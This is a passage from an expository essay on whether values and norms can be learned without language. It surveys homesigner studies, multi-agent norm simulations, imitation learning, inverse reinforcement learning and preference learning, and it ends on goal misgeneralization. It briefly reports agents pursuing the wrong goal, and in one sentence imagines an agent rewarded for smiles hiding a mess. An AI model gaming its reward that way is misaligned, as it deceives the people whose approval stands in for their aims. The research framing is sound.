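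People who fail a false-belief test may still consider other points of view. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* found that early users of the language easily represented several characters' perspectives when telling a story, and switched between them as readily as younger signers.

#### What language may add to a value

False beliefs matter to some moral judgements. Suppose a woman serves her guests spoiled meat that she believes is fresh. To excuse her, a guest has to recognise that she didn't know it was spoiled. Someone who assumes that everybody knows what is true may think she meant to make them ill. If language helps people keep track of beliefs, it should also help them distinguish accidents from malice and judge excuses. This is an inference from the Nicaraguan results, since the researchers did not ask the homesigners to judge anybody.

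Caring whether the guests fall ill requires much less. Gagne and Coppola describe the homesigners as sociable people with fairly typical relationships and working lives. They would find it hard to live like this without following many local norms, and some of them probably share their neighbours' values as well. But their families speak Spanish, so they are not an example of values arising among people who all lack language.

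The homesigners' ordinary social lives also don't show how they acquired their values, or whether they would keep to them when it meant giving something up. Their poor results on the false-belief tests are no reason to think that they lack values, because half of the Spanish speakers also failed the biscuit test, and they had heard their neighbours talk about right and wrong all their lives.

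## Simulated agents that learn norms from one another

The homesigners had no conventional language, but their families did, and nobody could rerun their childhoods with different companions. Simulated agents have no language unless a programmer gives them one, and researchers can run the same society many times with a single feature changed. Researchers also set every reward, so they don't have to infer the rewards from an agent's behaviour.

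When designers give agents a motive to conform, the agents' conformity is not a discovery. What each experiment shows therefore depends on which parts of a norm the designers wrote and which parts the agents learned from one another.

### A pointless taboo that helped agents learn a useful one

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied food taboos among reinforcement-learning agents. (Raphael Köster is not the Köster who tested infants' understanding of norms.) Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, looked for berries on a grid. Each berry was worth 4 points and came in one of 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. It might have eaten many other berries by then, so it had difficulty learning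 which colour was poisonous.

Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three kinds of society:

- In a society without taboos, firing the beam brought no reward.
- In a society with a useful taboo, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Any agent that hit it with the beam received 35 points, a profit of 15.
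- In a society with an additional, pointless taboo, eating one of the harmless colours had the same effect.

Under these rules, a punisher gains 15 points for hitting an offender and loses 20 for hitting anyone else, so punishing raises its score on average only if more than four in seven of its hits land on offenders. An agent that eats a forbidden berry gains 4 points but risks losing 35. Even if the berry is harmless and there is nothing else to eat, the agent does better on average to leave it alone once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 per cent.

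The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was a taboo, they first stopped punishing the innocent, then became better at punishing offenders. They ate fewer forbidden berries only after that, because a self-interested agent has no reason to obey a taboo until others enforce it.

Agents with two taboos broke the rules more often at first because they had more rules to break. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only one taboo, and they avoided the poison better. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods. In the third and fourth, the societies with two taboos earned significantly more reward overall (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), even after losses from punishment were counted. This advantage in reward did not last to the end of training. Some societies with one taboo, but none with two, also went back to punishing agents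 that had broken no rule.

The second taboo probably helps by giving agents more practice at punishing, since hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had proposed a related benefit in 2019, that pointless rules let members of a group see more often whether the group enforces its rules. In further experiments, the second taboo tended to help more when the grid was more crowded, when there were more kinds of berry, and when the poison took longer to work, though none of these trends was steady.

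The program specified which berries marked an agent as an offender and rewarded the others for punishing it, so the agents did not invent their taboos. The experiment shows how a group can learn to enforce and obey a rule it already has, and why a pointless rule might help, but it does not show where rules come from.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the rules arise from the agents' own behaviour. Sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills, so the group does best by planting only one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Every agent also has an incentive to eat rather than plant. Agents take on the colour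 they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so others can see who has been planting and which colour.

An agent can zap a neighbour, which freezes it for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards costs the neighbour 10 points. The agents learn from these zaps as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another in range, it either zaps it, which counts as disapproval, or doesn't, which counts as approval. All the agents receive a record of what the first agent saw and what it did.
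2. Each agent uses these records to train a private classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what is happening in a given scene.
3. An agent that zaps gets a bonus α if its classifier gives punishment a probability of at least 0.5, and pays a penalty β if it doesn't. An agent that holds back gets neither. In the main experiments β was twice α.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest. Agents that get zapped for planting the wrong colour, or for eating without planting, learn to stop.

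The bonus rewards agents for punishing as the group does, not for obeying. They learn to obey because they lose time and points when zapped.

Averaged over 20 runs, groups of these agents grew a single colour on more than half of the field. They collected more reward than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting what they lost to punishments. They also did better in a second game, in which a group had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. They zapped each other at least as often as ordinary learners did, so the improvement must have come from how they used the zaps.

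The same process can establish a norm that suits nobody. Suppose the agents happen to plant slightly more blue berries than other colours early on and zap those who don't plant. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonuses then strengthen it. Some groups ended up growing mostly blue berries, although every agent preferred red or green.

The game-theoretic concept of correlated equilibrium helps explain why such a norm can last. In a correlated equilibrium, everyone acts on a shared signal, and nobody gains by being the only one to ignore it. Drivers who obey traffic lights are an example, and they would be just as safe if red meant go and green meant stop. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) draws on this concept to develop an evolutionary theory of norms for the kinds of simulation that deep-learning researchers use.

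Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design to see which mattered. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose and then collapsed, possibly because once everybody stops doing something, the classifiers get no new examples of punishment for it and stop classifying it as forbidden. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided this by freezing the classifiers early.

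In another version, agents learned only from the zaps they saw themselves. They still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the public record. This version is closer to the life of a monkey, which sees only some of its group's quarrels.

These results lend some support to Fitzpatrick's story about chimpanzees that come to share a high-ranking companion's anger. If individuals tend to punish what they see others punish, a chance pattern can grow into a norm that the whole group enforces. But Vinitsky and colleagues programmed this tendency into their agents, so the experiment cannot explain where chimpanzees would get it.

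The simulation also makes it easier to apply Fitzpatrick's test of whether a mental representation of the rule causes the behaviour. In these agents, the classifier's prediction is a direct input to the choice of action, so a representation of what the group punishes does influence whom they punish. This does not settle whether that representation counts as mental.

#### Gentler signals

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated 100 agents moving between home, a park, a café and a clinic during a pandemic. Healthy agents could force a visibly ill one into quarantine, tell it that it was likely to be punished, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly. Norms emerged faster in societies that used messages and hints as well as punishment.

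The hints are the most relevant part for learners without language, but the agents did not have to work out what they meant. Tzeng and colleagues wrote the norm in advance and programmed each agent to treat a hint as a possible punishment, weighted at 30 per cent of a real one. A young animal would first have to learn that a cold reception is a response to what it just did.

### Inferring rules from what others refrain from doing

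In wild groups such as Forest Troop, social styles can persist without any punishment that researchers have detected. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) learn norms without sanctions. An agent that sees a hungry-looking neighbour walk past an apple it could easily have eaten can infer that there may be a rule against taking it.

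The agents live on a grid with apple orchards, private territories and a river. Pollution in the river slows the growth of apples, so somebody has to clean it. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". A newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible rules, some of which are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted. The newcomer gives each rule a probability of 5 per cent, and updates it after each step by Bayes' rule:

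new probability of a rule ∝ probability of what others did if the rule holds × old probability of the rule.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner does the same calculation for the possibility that the rule does not hold, then scales the two results so that they add up to 1. It calculates how likely an action is under a rule by working out how an agent that respects the rule would plan, with a penalty for any breach. Like many IRL methods, it assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that agents are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so.

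Suppose a neighbour's detour around an apple is twice as likely if taking the apple is forbidden. The odds that the rule exists start at 1 to 19 and double with each detour. After nine detours they are 512 to 19, a probability of about 96 per cent. In two of the four experiments, a learner began to obey a rule once the probability that it existed reached 95 per cent.

To keep the calculation manageable, the learner assumes that all the other agents already know the same set of rules, and it evaluates each rule as if it were the only one.

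#### What newcomers learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one newcomer among three experienced agents that followed five rules. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error can need millions. The exception was the rule that farmers must pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such rule.

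Newcomers also adopted many rules that nobody was following. By the end they had found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules they had adopted were real. For example, they learned that they must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. The other agents never moved in those conditions because they kept the river cleaner than that. Some of the mistaken rules were near-duplicates of real ones, such as one with a slightly different pollution limit.

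According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children also see norms in behaviour that is merely regular. The simulation suggests one possible reason. A learner that assumes others share a set of rules may conclude that something is forbidden just because it never happens.

#### Passing rules to later generations

In a further experiment, agents died after a fixed lifespan and novices with the same role replaced them. Six agents were alive at any time, two in each role, and three of the first six already knew the rules. A prohibition on overharvesting apples survived three generational cycles even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps.

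A novice cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties from only one other agent, but all the agents demonstrated the prohibitions. In this experiment, agents also chose again every ten steps which of their uncertain rules to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which gave novices even less to observe.

Groups consisting only of novices also came to agree on rules by trying some out and watching one another. Many of these rules were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. The groups needed no punishment to agree, because the researchers had given each agent a motive to obey whatever rules it believed in. An agent lost 1 point, the value of an apple, for breaking a prohibition. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that they studied how agents learn what the norms are, not how agents come to care about them.

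The researchers also wrote the list of possible rules. The agents never talk, but they start with concepts such as "property", "cleaner" and "pay", and can only discover rules on the list. An ape or an infant would have to form the concepts as well as choose among the rules. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) places these agents and those of Tzeng and colleagues in a recent shift from describing how norms emerge to designing how they should. Designing norms is a reasonable aim for engineers, but it makes the results less informative about how norms would arise without a designer.

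### Following a demonstrator and remembering the way

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents in simulated three-dimensional worlds with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. An agent earns 1 point for entering the next sphere in a hidden order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. With five spheres, it has a one-in-twelve chance of guessing a correct order. During training, a computer-controlled demonstrator that knows the order goes round the spheres. The agent can follow it, but gets no list of rules and no reward for copying.

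The agents needed several things to learn well from the demonstrator:

- A memory. Without one, they scored nothing.
- A demonstrator. Agents that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether.
- Attention to the demonstrator. While training, an agent also had to predict where the demonstrator was. Without this exercise, it treated the demonstrator as background and scored nothing.
- Interruptions. The demonstrator disappeared and reappeared at random. If it was always there, agents learned to follow it but not to remember the order.
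- Gradually harder worlds. These mattered for learning in complicated worlds, but not in simple ones.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent gained from the demonstrator with the formula

½ × (full − solo)/E + ½ × (half − solo)/E,

where E is the demonstrator's score and the other terms are the agent's scores when the demonstrator is present throughout ("full"), for the first half only ("half") or not at all ("solo"). An agent that ignores the demonstrator scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, because it earns as much as the demonstrator in the first case and half as much in the second. One that also remembers perfectly scores about 1.

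In simple worlds of fixed difficulty, agents learned first to follow the demonstrator, then to remember what it had shown them, and eventually to manage without it. They worked out the order of the spheres by trial and error, then completed the circuit more efficiently than the demonstrator did. Agents that had always been alone never reached this stage, so following seems to have taught the others enough about the task to explore it by themselves.

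#### How much they remembered

The researchers tested the best agents in new worlds, where the demonstrator stayed for 900 steps and then left for good. The agents continued to do well for several more periods of 900 steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps. They could also learn from the recorded movements of a human player, but these came from only one person, a member of the research team.

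To check that the agents were copying, Bhoopchand and colleagues used the same logic as the experiment in which chimpanzees lifted or slid a door. The agents earned the same reward for going round the spheres in either direction, and the demonstrator showed only one. In 1,000 trials, every circuit an agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

It is less clear whether the agents remembered the order of the colours or just a path across the landscape. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves, so that an agent would have to know the order to succeed.

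The agents also remembered the demonstrator's mistakes. If it took a wrong route and then left, they kept taking that route. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the project, describes an agent that kept following a demonstrator that began correctly but went wrong halfway through. Random errors mattered less, because agents could still work out and remember the route when up to 30 per cent of the demonstrator's movements were noise.

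### A guide that leads the wrong way

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired one of these agents with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, losing points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have detected the problem, because its recent reward was one of its inputs. A sensible agent would have followed the anti-expert to the first wrong sphere or two, then started to explore after losing points.

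The researchers had rewarded the agent only for visiting spheres in the right order, so the problem did not come from the reward function. But every demonstrator in training had known the order, so following the demonstrator had always earned reward. The goals of visiting the spheres in the right order and staying with the demonstrator therefore led to the same behaviour in training, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did for the agent in the video game.

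Both research teams suggest training agents with a wider range of partners, including incompetent ones and ones with different goals. An agent might then learn when to trust a demonstrator and when to explore. Shah and colleagues warn that designers may not foresee every kind of variety an agent will need.

The case also shows that persisting in a behaviour at a loss can be misleading evidence of a value. An animal that gives something up to keep behaving as its companions do may do so because it cares, but this agent gave up points because it had never learned to check whether following was a good idea. The vervet females that kept eating blue maize after leaving their group could also have failed to check. Persistence is more convincing evidence of a value if the animal has clearly noticed what it is giving up.

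### A route, a rule, a fear or a value

Each group of agents took something different from the others, and the experiments subjected it to different parts of the three tests:

| Experiment | What the agents learned | Did it come from others? | Did it carry over? | Did it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry taboos | To avoid berries that bring punishment | Yes, no group learned to avoid the poison without punishers | Not tested | Not tested, as punishers were always present |
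| Public sanctions | What the group punishes | Yes, different groups settled on different colours | Not tested outside the same game | Not tested in a new group |
| Rule inference | Rules from a written list | Yes, from watching experienced agents | Yes, to any situation the rule covers | Prohibitions did, obligations did not |
| Following a demonstrator | A route, or an order of colours | Yes, agents always took the direction they saw | The skill of copying did, but a remembered order may not | Yes, even when the route was wrong |

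The agents in the berry experiment seem to have learned the equivalent of a fear of punishment. They had no other reason to avoid the harmless forbidden berry, and if they kept training without the punishers, they would probably start eating it again. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents retained a route without any threat, but a route is a means of getting reward, not a preference about outcomes. The tendency to follow that Shah and colleagues exposed is more general, but the agent acquired it from the rewards it earned in training and not from the demonstrators, which had no such tendency.

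These agents could hardly have taken on a new value in the fullest sense, because their designers had fixed what counted as reward. What they learned from other agents could change only their habits and their predictions of where reward would come from. The same was true of the agents in Keßler and colleagues' grid, which stopped following what the expert had taught them once the reward moved.

The other two designs come closer to passing on a value, because what an agent finds rewarding depends partly on how others behave. In Vinitsky and colleagues' game, an agent from a blue-planting group may get a bonus for zapping a neighbour that a red-planting group would leave alone. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's design, once a newcomer infers the rule, it gets less reward for taking an apple it would previously have eaten, even though nobody will punish it.

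In both cases, however, the designers supplied one general motive, either to punish as the group does or to obey the group's rules, and the agents learned only how to apply it. This resembles normative conformity, except that the agents do not conform to gain acceptance. Their commitment can be shallow. If everyone else started taking the forbidden apples, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer would come to believe that the rule no longer existed and take them too.

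A better test would move an agent between groups, the way male vervets move. *NormGym* (2026) provides part of what this test would need. There, a newcomer enters a simulated community with a hidden norm, which it must infer from how the others behave and whom they punish. The norms are invented so that a model cannot succeed just by recalling norms from its earlier training.

Researchers could adapt this for agents that have never learned any language. They could raise an agent in a community that forbids one kind of berry, then move it to one where everybody eats that berry and nobody punishes anyone. The agent would need to keep learning, and the berry would have to be worth more than the others. If the agent tried the berry, found that it was worth more, and still went back to avoiding it, neither fear nor ignorance would be a good explanation. An agent with an ordinary fixed reward function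 would probably fail this test, so researchers would first have to build one whose rewards can change through experience with others and stay changed after it leaves them.

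## Agents that learn from human behaviour and non-verbal feedback

Engineers can infer a reward function from what people do and train an agent on it, rather than writing the rewards themselves. Oliveira, Li and colleagues tried this with generosity in *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025). They built on the finding that 19-month-olds from some cultural backgrounds share food more readily than others. In a University of Washington article about the work, one of the researchers says that children's values are more "caught" than "taught", and the team wanted to know whether an agent could learn values that way too.

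### Giving away onions

The researchers recruited 190 US adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs worked in adjoining kitchens, and each earned 10 points for every three-onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further. The participant could leave an onion on a shared counter for the other chef, but this left less time to make soup. Participants did not know that the other chef was a computer program, which called for help whenever it walked past the counter empty-handed.

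In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and White participants 0.14 (p < 0.001). Individuals varied much more than the group averages did, with standard deviations of 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants.

In the second round, participants worked in the harder kitchen. Half of them, chosen at random, had a partner that gave them onions, and the rest had one that never did. Everyone then returned to the easier kitchen. Those who had received help gave away significantly more onions than in the first round, while the others gave away about as many as before. This is better evidence of social influence than the difference between the cultural groups, because nobody can assign people to a culture at random. But the participants who gave more may have been returning a favour, or may have learned how much an onion on the counter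 helps.

The groups differed significantly only in the first round. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants. Men shared more than women, and this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. The difference between the cultural groups remained significant when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. Participants' pay did not depend on how many soups they made, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change if giving an onion cost real money.

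### A reward function for each group

The researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to the first round only:

1. They cut the play into short stretches. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the participant put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. There were 2,958 stretches, of which 476 (16 per cent) ended in a gift.
2. They described each moment with 18 numbers, which recorded such things as the chef's position relative to the stove, whether there was an onion on the shared counter, and whether the other chef had one.
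3. They set up a small neural network that turns these numbers into a reward, and trained an agent to earn as much of that reward as possible.
4. They compared how often the agent and the participants were in each situation. They then adjusted the network to raise the reward for situations that the participants had been in more often, and to lower it for those that the agent had been in more often.
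5. They repeated the last two steps to bring the agent's behaviour closer to the participants'.

This produced one reward function for each cultural group. The researchers also fitted one to the stretches that ended in a gift and one to those that did not, as examples of complete generosity and complete selfishness. They compared all four with a sharing ratio:

average reward per step when taking an onion to the counter / average reward per step when taking it to the pot.

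The Latino group's ratio was higher than the White group's, and both lay between the two extremes. Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for onions in the participant's own pot, but the Latino group's gave more than the White group's for an onion on the shared counter and for the other chef having one.

The ratio describes the reward function, not how many onions an agent gives away. According to the University of Washington article, the agent that learned from Latino players gave away more onions in the game. The paper supports this with the ratios and one example path for each agent, but does not report a count of onions given away.

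Each reward function also describes a group's average, which may not fit any member. A group in which a few people share readily and the rest never share could have the same average as one in which everybody shares a little, and an agent that learned from either group would be moderately generous.

### New kitchens and a donation task

Oliveira and colleagues applied the reward functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training. In three of them, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it. It took more steps in two and about the same number in the other. The Latino group's ratio was higher in every layout. The researchers' choice of features made the reward functions easier to transfer, since "onion on the counter" means the same thing in any kitchen.

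In the donation task, an agent decides at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or give 1 unit to a poorer agent. Both agents lose 1 or 2 units per step to expenses. Occasionally, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2.

The researchers linked the two tasks by hand. They treated an onion as an example of a resource, so "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". Each agent's reward for having the resource was 1. Its reward for the other agent having some was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, then trained each agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent with the Latino group's reward values donated more often.

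That number was the only difference between the two agents, and it largely settles the result in advance. For any policy, let M be what the agent earns from its own finances, and let O be how much of the time the other agent has money, with later steps discounted. Suppose policy A is best when the reward for the other agent's money is 0.08, and policy B is best when it is 0.27. Then

M(A) + 0.08 × O(A) ≥ M(B) + 0.08 × O(B)

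M(B) + 0.27 × O(B) ≥ M(A) + 0.27 × O(A).

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the Ms leaves 0.19 × O(B) ≥ 0.19 × O(A). So whatever the details of the task, the other agent will have money at least as much of the time under the best policy for the higher number as under the best policy for the lower one.

The designers were thus responsible for most of the transfer. They chose the features, decided which two to carry over, and recognised that giving money is like giving an onion. The strength of the agent's generosity came from the participants' behaviour, so this is still a form of transmission. But a value has to guide choice in new situations, and here the designers had to recognise that the new situation allowed for generosity.

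Nobody knows whether the transfer was correct, because no people played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether Latino and White participants differ in the game as the agents did. The participants might not differ, since people's generosity can depend on how they understand a situation. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

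Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington that the approach would scale with more, and more varied, data about each culture. More data would make the estimates of generosity more precise, but would not by itself provide features that apply outside the kitchen. The paper lists learning such features as future work.

### Choosing between short clips

Learning from demonstrations is also limited because people cannot demonstrate everything they want a machine to do. Few people could show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most could tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements to train agents in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

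In their method, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it towards whatever a neural network predicts will be rewarding. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot compare them. The network then adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices. It assumes that

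probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If clip 1 is ahead by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if it is ahead by 3, 95 per cent.

Training penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the network gave the chosen clip a probability of 73 per cent, and 1.31 if it gave 27 per cent. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, to limit how much one careless answer could distort the rewards.

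The simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those that received the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

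The agent received only choices between clips, with no words. But the paid workers who made most of the choices had read a short description of each task, so language had helped define the goal before the agent received any feedback. In one task, the instructions told workers to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and the agent learned better from their choices than from automatic comparisons based on the true reward.

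The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. The early clips had taught the network only part of what people wanted, and as the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged.

### Corrections, faces and approval

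A person who pushes a robot's arm to correct its movement is also comparing two movements. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the corrected movement serves the person's aims better than the original.

The timing of a correction is also informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They built one model from how people corrected the arm, assuming that each corrected movement was better than the one it replaced, and another from when people stepped in, assuming that the arm's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until then.

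In the runs that the researchers used to choose their settings, the model based on timing predicted the next intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the model based on how people corrected the arm. The second model predicted more accurately where people wanted the object to go. A model that combined the two approaches did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data. However, Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the models to control a robot, so they don't know whether a robot that learned from the models would need fewer corrections.

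Pushing a robot to correct it can be ambiguous because a push changes several things at once. Someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup, lengthen its path and change its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person move the objects instead. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot can infer that the laptop was the problem.

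They tested this in a scene where the robot should avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When they corrected the robot's movement, every model they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop, one model learned something close to the intended rule. That model started with hand-made information about each object's type and position relative to the robot, much as Oliveira and colleagues' agents started with hand-made features. They also made all the edits themselves, so we do not know how well the method would work with ordinary users.

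A person can guide a robot by hand without teaching it which goal to pursue. In *PAKT* (2026), a person can take over a robot's arm during reinforcement learning, and the robot also learns from the guided movements. But the reward comes from a separate program that checks whether the task has succeeded, so the guidance helps the robot learn how to reach a goal that the program determines.

#### Reactions that people do not have to plan

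People also react to what they see even when they aren't trying to teach. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that turns people's brain responses into rewards for a simulated robot arm, which had to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned much better than it did with a sparse reward, which gives little guidance along the way, and about as well as it did with a detailed reward that engineers had written.

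Agents can also learn from people's facial expressions. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's faces as they watched an agent perform a task imperfectly. They trained a neural network to relate the expressions to events in the task and the rewards those events brought. The network could then use live reactions to improve the agent, and could also help judge a robot's movements in a different task. However, to learn what the expressions meant, the network needed examples for which the researchers already knew the reward, whereas an infant has to work out what a frown means without such examples.

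In other systems, people deliberately signal approval or disapproval. According to Christiano and colleagues, an earlier system called TAMER learned a reward function from such feedback, but in tasks simple enough for an agent to learn quickly. In some other early systems, the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback, which would be impractical for a task that takes thousands of hours to learn.

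What an agent learns from approval depends on how its designers use the signal. An agent rewarded for smiles has a reason to produce them, and may do so by hiding a mess instead of clearing it up. If the designers instead treat smiles as evidence about which outcomes are good, the agent can pursue those outcomes even when nobody is smiling. The difference resembles that between conforming to win approval (normative conformity) and conforming because other people may know better (informational conformity). Researchers could test for it by blocking the agent's view of the person's face and checking whether its behaviour changes.

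### Demonstrations meant to teach

The participants in the cooking game did not know that an agent would learn from them. People who do know can choose actions that show the agent what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it.

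"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. She first makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1. But a robot that expects her to do what is best for herself would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, for a total worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 at the start, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of both, for a total worth 51.

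The same calculation shows when she should teach this way. Making two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each always gives 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55.

A demonstration meant to teach can carry more information than ordinary behaviour. A person who considered only the two items she makes herself would make one of each only if she valued both kinds equally (θ = 0.5), so her choice would show only which kind she preferred. A person who is teaching also makes one of each to show that her preference is weak. If every value of θ is equally likely, the teacher's choice carries about 1.4 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for the other person's.

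Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot round a grid with areas of high and low reward. An expert demonstration typically went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. Demonstrations designed for teaching also visited other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that saw the teaching demonstrations inferred the rewards more accurately and did better afterwards. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger problems of this kind. The best policy for the human again involved teaching, and the robot did better when it treated the human's actions as attempts to teach.

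These teachers were algorithms with information about how the robot would learn. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it in the best way, because a good teacher must also consider how the robot learns.

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a robot that reads a teacher's actions as ordinary behaviour with one that reads ordinary behaviour as teaching. The paper proves that the first robot and its human partner do better than the second pair in any game where both players receive the same reward. Designers who are unsure how people will behave should therefore be wary of building a robot that assumes people are teaching it. According to the theory of natural pedagogy, infants use signals such as eye contact to tell when they are being taught.

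### Running past the coin

Even if an agent receives the right rewards, it may not learn to pursue the thing being rewarded. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, and it usually ran past the coin once the coin was no longer at the right-hand end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59 per cent of them. A simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it almost as often, because the coin was frequently in its path. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

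Armstrong and colleagues then let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward. Their proprietary method produced two guesses about the goal, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". They trained one agent to pursue both. For another agent, a person could pick the correct guess by choosing between two pictures.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
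| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursued both guesses | 65.42% |
| Agent that pursued the guess a person picked | 71.70% |

A single choice between pictures was therefore very useful, but only after the method had found two guesses that a person could tell apart.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had one part that chose actions and another that forecast reward. The forecasts were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the forecasts were highest just before the wall. The part that chose actions had apparently learned to move right and the part that forecast reward had learned to expect it at the wall, so neither had learned the intended goal.

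#### How much variety is enough

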